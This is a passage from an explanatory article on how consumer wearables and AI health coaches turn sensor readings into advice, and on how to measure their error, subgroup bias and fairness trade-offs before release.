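# Testing AI health guidance before release: data bias, range of valid use and error

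## How a body signal becomes health advice

AI health guidance is software that uses a person's data to estimate their state of health and then gives them an interpretation or a recommendation. The data come from watches, rings, patches and phones, and increasingly from medical records and laboratory tests. The output ranges from a nightly sleep score to an open-ended conversation with a chatbot.

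Fitness trackers have counted steps and heartbeats for well over a decade. In 2025 and 2026, the largest technology companies began to combine many readings into scores for general condition and to use language models (the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots) to interpret the numbers for users. The potential audience is very large. In January, Goldman's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported OpenAI's count of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, the figure in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) was more than 300 million. These people usually get their answers with no clinician present, so the quality of the answers depends on the steps that produced them.

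### From light on the skin to a sentence

The Series 12 and Ultra 4 watches, which Apple (2026) announced in September, are a convenient example because we can trace one reading most of the way from body signal to health advice.

Green light-emitting diodes on the back of the watch shine into the skin of the wrist. Blood absorbs green light strongly. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the small vessels under the skin, so slightly less light returns to a sensor next to the diodes. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). The sensor records only a rapid series of light readings, and the pulse accounts for a small part of that signal. Most of the returning light depends on the skin, the tissue beneath it and how snugly the strap holds the watch.

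Movement distorts the pulse signal. When the arm swings, the watch shifts against the skin and blood moves in the vessels, and a runner's stride can produce a rhythm that looks much like a pulse. Watches therefore carry an accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions. Software compares its readings with the pulse signal, discards stretches where movement obscures the pulse, and filters out changes too slow or too fast to be heartbeats. The cleaned signal is already partly an inference, because an engineer had to decide what counts as noise. At night, the accelerometer also provides evidence of sleep when the wrist is still, although it measures only movement.

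Next, software finds the peak of each pulse wave and measures the time between peaks. If four successive intervals last 1,000, 1,040, 980 and 1,020 milliseconds, their average is 1,010 milliseconds, and dividing 60,000 by 1,010 gives a heart rate of about 59 beats a minute. Heart rate variability (HRV) measures how uneven the intervals are. One common way to calculate it is to square the differences between neighbouring intervals (here 40, −60 and 40), average the squares and take the square root, which gives about 48 milliseconds. The new watches measure heart rate every five seconds and HRV as often as every five minutes.

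Some of these quantities are estimated more directly than others. Heart rate is fairly direct, because each pulse at the wrist normally matches one heartbeat. Blood pressure is much less direct. An optical sensor applies no pressure to the artery, so software has to infer blood pressure from features of the pulse wave that tend to change with it.

The watch then combines several estimates into a score. Apple's "readiness" feature turns recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score, which is itself a combined score, into a number from 0 to 10 and one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It. Apple developed the algorithm with exercise scientists and physicians, using data from its Heart and Movement Study. Unlike heart rate, readiness can't be measured directly, so a score of 6 can be judged correct only under some definition of what the body is ready for.

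In the last step, a language model turns numbers into prose. In an illustration from OpenAI's launch announcement, ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. The model received a record that other software had already interpreted, not the sensor's light readings. The missed workout is also an inference, since a watch left on its charger would leave the same gap in the record. The model's response can also vary for the same data. ChatGPT Health gave different grades when the Washington Post repeatedly asked it to grade the same watch data.

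Some researchers now replace the hand-built middle of this chain with a learned one. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) present SensorFM, a Google model that compresses minute-by-minute records from five kinds of sensor into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the record. Small predictors use the embedding to estimate 35 things, including insulin resistance and heart risk, and a language model uses those estimates to write a health summary. Four clinicians rated such summaries for 31 real people as more personal, better fitted to the context and safer than summaries for which the language model had processed the wearable data directly. The summaries were not rated statistically worse than ones written from true measurements, though 31 people is a small sample for ruling out a difference. The comparison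 supports keeping a separate estimation step between the sensor and the text.

### The terms for checking an estimate

To check an estimate, a tester compares it with a measurement from an accepted method, called the reference method. For heart rate, this is an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. For blood pressure it is a cuff, and for sleep it is a night in a laboratory with electrodes on the scalp. The error is the estimate minus the reference measurement.

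Company announcements often report how a device ranks rather than how large its error is. Apple ran a study of more than 1,000 people from a range of demographic groups in July and August 2026, and found that its watch had the highest heart rate accuracy among leading wearables. A device can rank first and still be off by several beats per minute. The result also concerns only heart rate, so it doesn't show how well the readiness score works.

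Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Some carry a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory value. Labels are scarce because someone has to test each person at about the time the sensor is recording. Developers can get around this shortage by training the model on unlabelled data first. For SensorFM, researchers hid parts of unlabelled sensor records from five million people and trained the model to fill them in. They then used labelled data from 13,985 people in three studies to fit and test its health predictions.

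A study population is the group on whom developers train or test a system, and the served population is everyone who uses it after release. The two can differ in age, illness, skin tone or how they wear the device, so a test result applies only to the study population unless someone shows that it also holds for the served population.

Labels and study populations also matter because a prediction can depend less on the sensor than a user would expect. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared SensorFM with models that received demographic facts but no sensor data. SensorFM performed better on 24 of 30 tasks. The demographic models still did well on several heart-risk scores, which the researchers explain by noting that the formulas for those scores already include such facts. A user who sees such an estimate on a watch may be learning mostly what is typical for people of the same age and sex.

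### What the main products take in

Three companies' products illustrate the range on offer in late 2026, and they differ in how much of the chain each company controls.

OpenAI controls only the last part of this process. It opened ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to a small group from a waiting list, who could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and the food diary MyFitnessPal. On 23 July it launched a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, for adults in the United States on the web and on iPhones, including those with free accounts. This version accepts Apple Health data, records from US hospital systems, and data from the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health. Readings from a watch or ring arrive through Apple Health. OpenAI warns that some device makers' own scores may not transfer, and that a medication can stay listed after the patient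 has stopped taking it. With permission, ChatGPT can now use all this data in any conversation, including one about where to eat. OpenAI made that change after finding that early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated health space.

Google makes Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches as well as the AI coach that uses their readings. Earlier in 2026 it replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, which works with both kinds of device and can exchange data with Apple Health, according to Bhatia's *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* (2026). The app's Health Coach runs on Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini combines the readings from the watch or band with sleep quality, the day's weather and any meals and drinks the user has logged, according to *A Google Health végre nem csak AI szövegfalat hány a képünkbe* on the Hungarian technology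 site PCWPlus. Some users did not want the coach, and since August the app has let users hide it, according to TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*.

Google also sells a set of features called Health Guardian, which it extended to its $99 Fitbit Air band in October (Li, *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*, 2026). One of them, Blood Pressure Trends, produces a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure without a cuff reading. Google's small print describes the feature as "intended for general wellness and informational purposes only" (Boxall, *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust*, 2026).

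Apple has sold watches with a sleep score and notifications of possible chronic high blood pressure since September 2025. Readiness and the more frequent heart readings require one of the two new watches, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign*. The larger change is a new Health app. Apple released iOS 27.2 in October without it, put it into a test version of iOS 27.3 on 4 November and promised a public release before the end of the year, according to *Redesigned Health app expands language support*. On 22 November, Espósito (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027*.

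The app will draw on the phone, the watch, AirPods, clinical records, laboratory results and other companies' apps, and will use the iPhone's camera to assess balance and strength. It will use some of these data to calculate a Health Age, which compares a user's body with their actual age. The calculation can include resting heart rate, sleep, HRV and VO2 max (the most oxygen a person can use in hard exercise). A watch's VO2 max reading is also an estimate, so Health Age, like readiness, is calculated from other estimates.

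### Why release to consumers differs from clinical use

In a clinic, a doctor usually orders a test for a reason, knows roughly how far to trust the device, and can repeat a surprising result before acting on it. A consumer product sends its output directly to the wearer, without a professional checking it first. In the United States, companies can often sell such a product as a general wellness product, a low-risk category that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review before sale.

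The companies ask users to do the missing check themselves. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, and Apple labels its Vitals app as not for medical use. A British poll of 2,000 adults, which Boxall cites, suggests that many users skip this step. About 60% had looked at data from a wearable and not understood them. More than 60% searched online for answers, and only 28% consulted a medical professional. Those who do ask may get little help. Boxall showed wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments, and each time they said that such devices are not very reliable. This is one person's experience, as Boxall concedes, but it suggests that professionals may disregard the app that sent the user to them.

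Consumer release also changes who receives the output. Most people who wear a health tracker do not have the condition that a given alert is meant to detect, so a smaller share of alerts are correct than in a study of patients, even when the device performs exactly as it did in testing. Suppose an alert fires for 80% of people with a condition and 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients referred for testing, 300 might have the condition. The alert would fire for 240 of them and 70 of the others, so about 77% of alerts would be correct. Among 1,000 ordinary buyers, perhaps 20 have the condition. The alert would fire for 16 of them and 98 of the others, so only 14% of alerts would be correct. This percentage is called the alert's predictive value, and a company cannot take the value for consumers directly from a study of patients.

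### Three questions to ask before release

Before releasing a system that turns body signals into health advice, a developer has to ask whether the data are skewed, for whom and when the estimate holds, and how large the error has become by the time the advice reaches the user. Developers can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

Suppose a company tests a wristband against an electrocardiogram on 500 healthy adults. The average error is zero overall and for every age group and skin tone, so nothing in the study suggests skewed data. The company then sells the band to the general public, including people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which some beats push too little blood to the wrist to make a detectable pulse. One buyer's heart beats 90 times a minute, but the band detects 78 pulses. The sensor is the same one the company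 tested, and the study contained no mistake, but it included nobody with atrial fibrillation.

Even for the healthy adults, an accurate heart rate does not guarantee an accurate score. In the earlier example of four intervals from the watch, if the software places the peak between the first two intervals 20 milliseconds late, the intervals become 1,020, 1,020, 980 and 1,020 milliseconds. Their average is unchanged, so the heart rate is still 59, but HRV drops from 48 to 33 milliseconds. A real calculation uses far more beats, which reduces the effect of a single error but not of frequent ones. If the readiness score relies on HRV, the wearer may see "Pace Yourself" when the score should be "Ready", even though the heart rate on the same screen is correct.

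## Measuring error, overall and group by group

To find out whether a device gives wrong readings, and for whom, a tester measures each person with both the device and the reference method at about the same time and records the differences.

Suppose five people wear a band that estimates systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A cuff gives 120, 100, 125, 160 and 100. The band gives 126, 96, 135, 152 and 101, so its errors are +6, −4, +10, −8 and +1. Five people are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to show how the usual summaries of error work.

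| Measure | Formula (e is each error, n the number of errors) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Σe ÷ n | +1 mmHg |
| Standard deviation (SD) | √(Σ(e − mean error)² ÷ (n − 1)) | 7.3 mmHg |
| Limits of agreement | mean error ± 1.96 × SD | −13.3 to +15.3 mmHg |
| Root mean square error | √(Σe² ÷ n) | 6.6 mmHg |
| Mean absolute relative difference | Σ(size of e ÷ reference) ÷ n, as a percentage | 4.6% |

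The mean error shows whether the device reads high or low overall. Because positive and negative errors cancel, the mean can be near zero even when individual readings have large errors. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors scatter around the mean. Bland and Altman combined the two into the limits of agreement, which they explained to doctors in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986). If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

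Root mean square error combines mean error and scatter in one number. Its square is the mean error squared plus the variance (the SD squared, here calculated with n instead of n − 1). A band that always reads 6 mmHg high therefore has the same root mean square error as a band with no mean error but an SD of 6 mmHg. Subtracting 6 mmHg from every reading would fix the band that reads high, but no constant adjustment would reduce the other band's scatter.

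Tests of glucose sensors often use mean absolute relative difference, and studies of activity trackers use the same calculation under the name mean absolute percentage error. This measure has no sign, so it can't show whether a device reads high or low. According to *Disagreements in physical activity monitor validation study guidelines create challenges*, the Consumer Technology Association nevertheless recommends only this percentage for activity monitors, while the European research network INTERLIVE also recommends a Bland–Altman analysis.

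The sign convention for errors also needs checking. *Comprehensive comparison of Apple Watch and Fitbit monitors in a free-living setting* subtracts the device's reading from the reference value, so its positive errors mean that the device read low.

Even with a mean error of 0 and an SD of 8 mmHg, about one reading in five is off by more than 10 mmHg, enough to make a pressure of 125 look like 135 or 115. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which about 21% of values lie more than 1.25 standard deviations (here, 10 mmHg) from the mean. The limits of agreement, about −16 to +16 mmHg, show this spread much more clearly than the mean error does.

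These figures describe the error well only if it is similar across the whole range of readings, and often it isn't. A blood pressure model whose estimates stay close to the average might read 6 mmHg high for people at 100 and 6 low for people at 140. Its mean error could be zero even though it gives false reassurance to the people with the highest pressure. To detect this problem, Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements and looking for a slope or a widening spread. Researchers can also test for a slope directly, as in *Activity Metrics from the ActiGraph GT9X Link and ActiGraph LEAP*, a recent comparison of two activity monitors. If the spread grows in proportion to the reading, percentage limits describe the errors better than limits in fixed units.

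### Why a high correlation proves little

Companies and researchers often report the correlation between a device's readings and those of a reference device. The correlation is 1 when the points on a graph fall on any rising straight line, even if every reading is wrong. For example, a band that reads exactly 15 beats per minute too high for everyone has a correlation of 1 with the electrocardiogram.

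Bland and Altman showed that two instruments can correlate strongly and still give very different readings. They had 17 colleagues and relatives blow into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the mean difference was only about 2 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the readings could differ by almost 80 litres per minute in either direction. They judged that unacceptable for clinical use.

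Correlation also depends on who takes part in the study. Suppose a blood pressure band's errors have an SD of 8 and are unrelated to the true pressure. Among people whose true pressures have an SD of 20, the correlation is about 0.93. Among people whose true pressures have an SD of only 8, it drops to about 0.71, although the band is just as accurate. A company can raise the correlation by recruiting more people with very high and very low readings.

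A narrow study population can also make the error measures misleading. If participants' systolic blood pressure averages 120 mmHg with a standard deviation (SD) of 8, the errors of a band that always displays 120 have a mean of 0 and an SD of 8. Testers should therefore compare a device's errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average for people of the same age and sex, and recruit people across the range of blood pressures in which the device will be used.

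### When the reference is wrong too

So far we have treated the cuff reading as the true value, but it also has an error. When the errors of the device and the reference are independent, their variances add. If a band with an error SD of 6 is tested against a cuff with an error SD of 5, the differences between their readings will have an SD of √(36 + 25), or 7.8. Even with a perfect band, the differences would have an SD of 5 because of the cuff's error.

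Repeated measurements with the same instrument help to separate random variation in its readings from differences in how instruments respond to each person. Bland and Altman had each person use each of their breathing meters twice. From their figures, variation between repeated readings on the same meter accounts for about 40% of the variance in the disagreement between meters. The rest comes from the meters responding differently to different people, which averaging repeated readings would not remove.

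A constant error in the reference can hide the band's own error. If the cuff reads 4 mmHg high, a band that agrees with it perfectly also reads 4 mmHg high, but the test will report a mean error of zero. If the cuff reads high only for some people, for example because it is too small for their arms, an accurate band will seem to read low for them. The tester would then report a differential bias (a difference in mean error between groups) caused by the cuff. If the band shares the cuff's error for those people, the test will show no bias even though the band reads high for them.

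### How an average hides a group

Suppose a band works well for 90% of its users and reads high for the other 10%, with the same scatter within each group.

| | Mean error (mmHg) | SD (mmHg) | Root mean square error (mmHg) | Off by more than 10 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90%) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| Smaller group (10%) | +8 | 6 | 10 | 37% |
| Everyone | +0.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 12% |

The overall mean error is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. The overall variance is the variance within the groups (36) plus a term for the distance between their means (0.9 × 0.1 × 8²), which comes to 41.76, so the overall SD is about 6.5. A common limit for blood pressure devices is a mean error of no more than 5 and an SD of no more than 8. The band meets this limit overall but not in the smaller group, where the mean error is 8.

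Recruiting more people from the smaller group does not solve this by itself. Even if that group made up 60% of the study, the mean error would be 4.8 and the SD about 7.2, so the band would still pass. The tester has to calculate the result for each group separately.

Measuring error group by group requires knowing which groups to look at. Companies usually choose from the characteristics they have recorded, such as age and sex, and many publish little even on those. A review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved by the FDA come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

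Bissoto and colleagues also looked for groups that nobody had named in advance. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and its overall accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87. Across groups defined by recorded facts, such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam, accuracy ranged from about 0.80 to 0.94. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and a description of each image from a separate AI model. Accuracy in these clusters ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. One of the worst clusters contained many images with pacemakers, and in another the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone.

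Some of that spread comes from the method. A cluster formed partly from positive predictions will contain many false alarms, and accuracy also depends on the share of people with an enlarged heart, which ranged from 8% to 61% between clusters. Several clusters had no clear explanation in the recorded facts. Clustering is therefore a good way to find suspicious groups, which a tester should then define by something observable and check in new data.

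### How many people each group needs

A group's mean error is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of people in that group. The standard error of the mean is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. With an SD of 8 mmHg and 30 people, the standard error is about 1.5 mmHg, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 mmHg either side of the mean. If the measured mean error is +3 mmHg, the true value could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to +6 mmHg. The limits of agreement are less certain, and the confidence interval for each extends about 5 mmHg either side.

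Comparing two groups takes more people, because both means are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With an SD of 8 and a gap of 2 mmHg, n is about 250 per group. Halving the gap quadruples n. With thirty people in each group, a study would detect the 2 mmHg gap only about one time in six and need a gap of nearly 6 mmHg to reach 80% power.

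With small groups, the verdict on a device can also depend on which volunteers take part, as it did for 18 of the 34 oximeters (fingertip blood oxygen sensors) in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*.

### Repeated readings from the same person

A watch that measures heart rate every five seconds produces 720 readings an hour, but these are not 720 independent tests of its accuracy. They all come from one person, whose wrist and way of wearing the strap stay the same. If the watch reads high for that person at noon, it will probably read high at one o'clock.

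Suppose ten people provide 100 blood pressure readings each. The average error varies between people with an SD of 6 mmHg, and individual errors vary around each person's average with an SD of 5.3 mmHg, giving a combined SD of 8 mmHg. If the tester treats the readings as 1,000 independent ones, the mean error appears accurate to within about 0.5 mmHg. The correct calculation divides the variance between people by the number of people, ten, and only the variance within people by 1,000. This gives an uncertainty of about 4.3 mmHg, more than eight times as large. Another thousand readings from the same ten people would barely reduce it.

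The limits of agreement can be too narrow for the same reason. In a follow-up article, *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* (2007), Bland and Altman cite a comparison of heart-output monitors with 2,390 observations from just seven patients. They estimate the variance between people and within people separately, add the two, and take the square root to get the standard deviation (SD). In their own example, with 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients, this changed the SD only from 0.96 to 0.99. The difference grows with the number of readings per person.

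Averaging each person's readings before calculating the limits is also a problem, because the resulting limits apply to the average of that many readings and are too narrow for a product that shows the user one reading at a time.

### Overlapping groups and multiple comparisons

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss errors that affect particular combinations of characteristics. For example, a blood pressure band might read an average of 4 mmHg too high for older women and younger men, and 4 mmHg too low for older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, the mean error is zero for women, men, older people and younger people, so checking sex and age separately would miss these errors.

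Checking combinations of characteristics quickly reduces the number of people in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin tones make 48 groups. A study of 500 people would have about ten people per group, and 250 per group would require 12,000 people. The usual ways of expressing uncertainty also fail when groups are very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that confidence intervals from bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) are unreliable when samples are extremely small.

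Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, a tester who makes 20 independent comparisons on a device with no real gaps has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to meet a level of 0.25%. Detecting a 2 mmHg gap with 80% power then takes about 480 people in each group instead of 250. Without the extra people, the correction makes real gaps easier to miss, and in a safety test, missing a real gap may be more harmful than raising a false alarm.

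A sensible compromise is to name in advance a few groups for which there is a physical or medical reason to expect trouble, and to recruit enough people to test each group properly. The tester can still search the remaining combinations, as long as they treat anything they find there as a lead to follow up. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a software toolbox that can help with this search by calculating uncertainty, correcting for multiple comparisons and looking for notable subgroups.

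### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A company tests thirty people with light skin and thirty with dark skin, finds a gap of 1 mmHg and reports no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −3 to +5, so the data are compatible with no gap but also with one of 5 mmHg. A significance test assumes that the groups are equal unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, and a small or noisy study will usually fail to reject it. Relying on such tests would give a company an incentive to recruit fewer people.

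The same mistake occurs when researchers compare a device with its reference. *Methodological Shortcomings of Wrist-Worn Heart Rate Monitors Validations* adds that the ordinary t test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting agreement over a very small systematic error.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then assumes that the true gap lies outside it unless the data show otherwise. The usual method is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With a margin of 3 mmHg, the data must rule out a gap of −3 or lower in one test and a gap of +3 or higher in the other. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3.

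In the company's study, the 90% interval runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 mmHg, so the company has not shown equivalence. If it had found the same 1 mmHg gap with 250 people in each group, the interval would have run from about −0.2 to +2.2 mmHg, which would have shown equivalence. A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the measured gap were 1.6 mmHg with groups of that size, the tester could conclude that it is probably real but too small to matter.

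The number of people needed again depends on the margin. If the true gap is zero, a study needs about 275 people in each group to have 80% power to show that the gap is smaller than 2 mmHg, or about 120 in each group for a margin of 3 mmHg.

The margin for health advice should come from the size of error that would change the advice. Activity monitor studies often use 10% of the reference average, as *Comparison of raw accelerometry data from ActiGraph, Apple Watch, Garmin, and Fitbit* did. For a blood pressure of 120 mmHg, that would allow an error of 12 mmHg, which is far too much. *Limited Interchangeability of Smartwatches and Lace-Mounted IMUs for Running Gait Analysis* allowed 5% either way, citing precedent and the fact that changes of 5 to 10% in a runner's step rate measurably alter the load on the legs.

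In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of medical pulse oximeters collect clinical data on whether performance is "non-disparate" across skin pigmentation. Testers need to compare the groups' standard deviations or limits of agreement as well as their mean errors, because two groups can have the same mean error while one has twice the scatter.

### When the output is an alert

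An alert about a possible condition is either right or wrong, so it needs other measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who receive an alert. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who receive no alert, and the false positive rate is the remaining share, who receive one anyway.

Measuring sensitivity requires testing people who got no alert, and studies of consumer devices do not always test all of them. Undark's *Making Sense of Data From Wearable Health Trackers* describes a smartwatch study of nearly 419,300 adults in which atrial fibrillation was confirmed in about a third of the people who sought care after an irregular pulse notification. That figure does not measure how many cases the watch missed.

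Sensitivity in a group also depends only on the members who have the condition, so the samples have to be much larger. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70%, with 80% power, takes about 290 people with the condition in each group. If 2% of users have it, the company would have to recruit about 14,500 people per group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated such audits on synthetic patients. Across 15 characteristics, such as race and age, the number of significant results correlated only loosely with the raw size of the gap in error rates (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation was stronger (0.78) when the researchers measured each gap relative to the smallest one that the sample could reliably detect. They also point out that an audit reports the same absence of a significant gap whether there is no gap, the auditor looked at the wrong features or the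 group was too small.

Many alerts begin as a risk score, such as a 20% chance of high blood pressure. The score is calibrated if about 20% of the people who receive it have high blood pressure, and calibrated by group if this holds in every group. If 30% of the women with a score of 20% have the condition, but only 15% of the men, the score understates the risk for women and overstates it for men. (Calibration to a user, in which the wearer supplies a known cuff reading, is a separate procedure.)

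### Why equal errors and equal calibration conflict

When a condition is more common in one group than in another, a model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration across the two groups.

An alert can have the same error rates in two groups and still be correct more often in the group where the condition is more common. For example, an alert might have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Among 1,000 people in group A, 200 have the condition. The alert fires for 160 of them and for 80 of the other 800, so two-thirds of alerts are correct. Among 1,000 people in group B, 50 have the condition. The alert fires for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of alerts are correct.

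The company could adjust the system so that half of all alerts are correct in both groups, with sensitivity still at 80%. Then 160 healthy people in group A would receive an alert, which is 20% of them, compared with 40 in group B, or about 4%. A healthy person in group A would be nearly five times as likely to get a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship in one equation, where p is the share of the group with the condition:

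false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × sensitivity

If p differs between groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal across groups unless prediction is perfect. Chouldechova studied scores that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, but the equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction. For a simple alert of this kind, calibration by group means equal predictive value across groups.

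The conflict is just as strict for risk scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a system can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. The requirements are calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people without it.

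A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group with the condition, y the average score of people who have it, and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranged, this gives x = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups but p is not, the equation can hold in both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions conflict in the same way even if they only have to hold approximately.

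In simulations by Roy and colleagues, giving each group its own alert threshold reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the scores for each group improved calibration more, but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 runs. A developer who improves one of these measures can't assume that the other has improved.

Differences in error rates between groups are, on their own, weak evidence that a model is faulty. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that false positive rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so a group with many healthy people just above the alert threshold will have more false alarms. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model for each group will generally perform differently across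 groups whose health differs, which makes equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing people from different groups who are similar in other relevant ways. Suppose a band has larger errors for older people, who also tend to have higher blood pressure. The tester can compare older and younger people with similar pressures. If the gap disappears, the band has a problem with high pressure rather than age itself, and engineers know where to look. Older users still receive worse readings, so the company must also report the uncorrected gap. Both comparisons may mislead if the data are unrepresentative, for example because the study left out the sickest people in one group.

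### A minimum standard or equal error

A company that finds a gap in error between groups has to decide what counts as good enough. It could require equal error in every group or set a minimum standard of accuracy for every group.

The main argument against requiring equality is that a company can achieve it by making the product worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and illustrate it with a hypothetical lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can change some uncertain "low risk" results for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can close the rest of the gap only by missing more cancers among white patients. If sensitivity had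 risen from 70% to 78% for Black patients and was 90% for white patients, equality would mean missing another 120 cancers among every 1,000 white patients who have the disease, without benefiting any Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this is a natural result of maximising accuracy while enforcing equality. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the software changes those predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. They propose minimum rates for every group instead.

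Their argument is especially strong for health guidance, because an accurate reading for one user doesn't make another's less accurate. But a low minimum standard can make a gap between groups look acceptable. If the required sensitivity is 75%, a company could stop improving its system when sensitivity is 95% for one group and 76% for another, and the second group may well be one that medicine already serves badly. Measuring the gap is therefore still useful, even if release doesn't require closing it completely.

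The stronger rule sets a minimum standard for every group and requires the company to publish any gap between groups that meet it and explain why it could not improve the worse result. The standard should cover false alarms as well as missed cases, since a company can raise sensitivity by sending more alerts. The company also needs enough data to show that the alert meets the standard in each group. If an alert detects 40 of 50 cases in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the company has not shown that the alert meets a minimum of 75%. If it detected 320 of 400 cases, the interval would start just above 75%, and the company would have shown that the alert meets the minimum.

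## Why the same sensor errs differently on different bodies

Testing a device on each group separately can show that it reads high for some people, but engineers also need to know where the error comes from. In an optical sensor, much of the error arises before any software runs, because the light passes through skin, fat and blood vessels that differ from person to person.

### What the body does to the light

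Light from the sensor crosses the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, which contains the pigment melanin but no blood. It then scatters through the tissue and vessels below, and some of it crosses the epidermis again on its way to the detector. Melanin absorbs more green light than red, and more red than infrared. Darker skin contains more melanin, so it returns less light at all of these wavelengths, and the loss is largest for green.

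Suppose 1,000 units of light return from lightly pigmented skin, and the pulse makes that amount vary by 10 units, or 1%. If darker skin returns only 400 units, the pulse makes it vary by 4 units, which is still 1%. But the detector's electrical noise does not shrink with the signal. If the noise is 1 unit, the pulse is ten times as large as the noise on the lighter skin but only four times as large on the darker skin. A brighter light can compensate, but it uses more battery power.

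Fat contains little blood, so a thick layer of it weakens the pulse signal. Cold hands or poor circulation weaken the pulse itself. Tattoo ink lies just below the epidermis, and dark ink can absorb so much green light that a watch cannot detect the pulse. A strap that is too loose lets in room light and allows the sensor to slide, while one that is too tight squeezes the small vessels shut. Movement shifts blood in the veins, which then seem to pulse like arteries.

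FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, an information page for the public, adds smoking and nail polish to the factors that can distort an oxygen reading. Carbon monoxide from smoke binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the sensor registers the result much as it would oxygen-rich blood.

### Why oxygen is harder to measure than pulse

A watch counts heartbeats by timing the peaks in its green-light signal, and halving a peak's height doesn't change when it occurs. Skin pigment, which makes the peaks smaller, should therefore have little effect on a heart rate reading until they are almost as small as the noise. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, a systematic review, cites an experiment by Fallow and colleagues in which green light gave the clearest signal at rest for all skin types, and green or blue light did so during movement.

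A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It needs two colours because haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, while the difference in infrared is smaller and runs the other way. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part, and then divides the red result by the infrared one:

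R = (red pulse ÷ red steady light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ infrared steady light)

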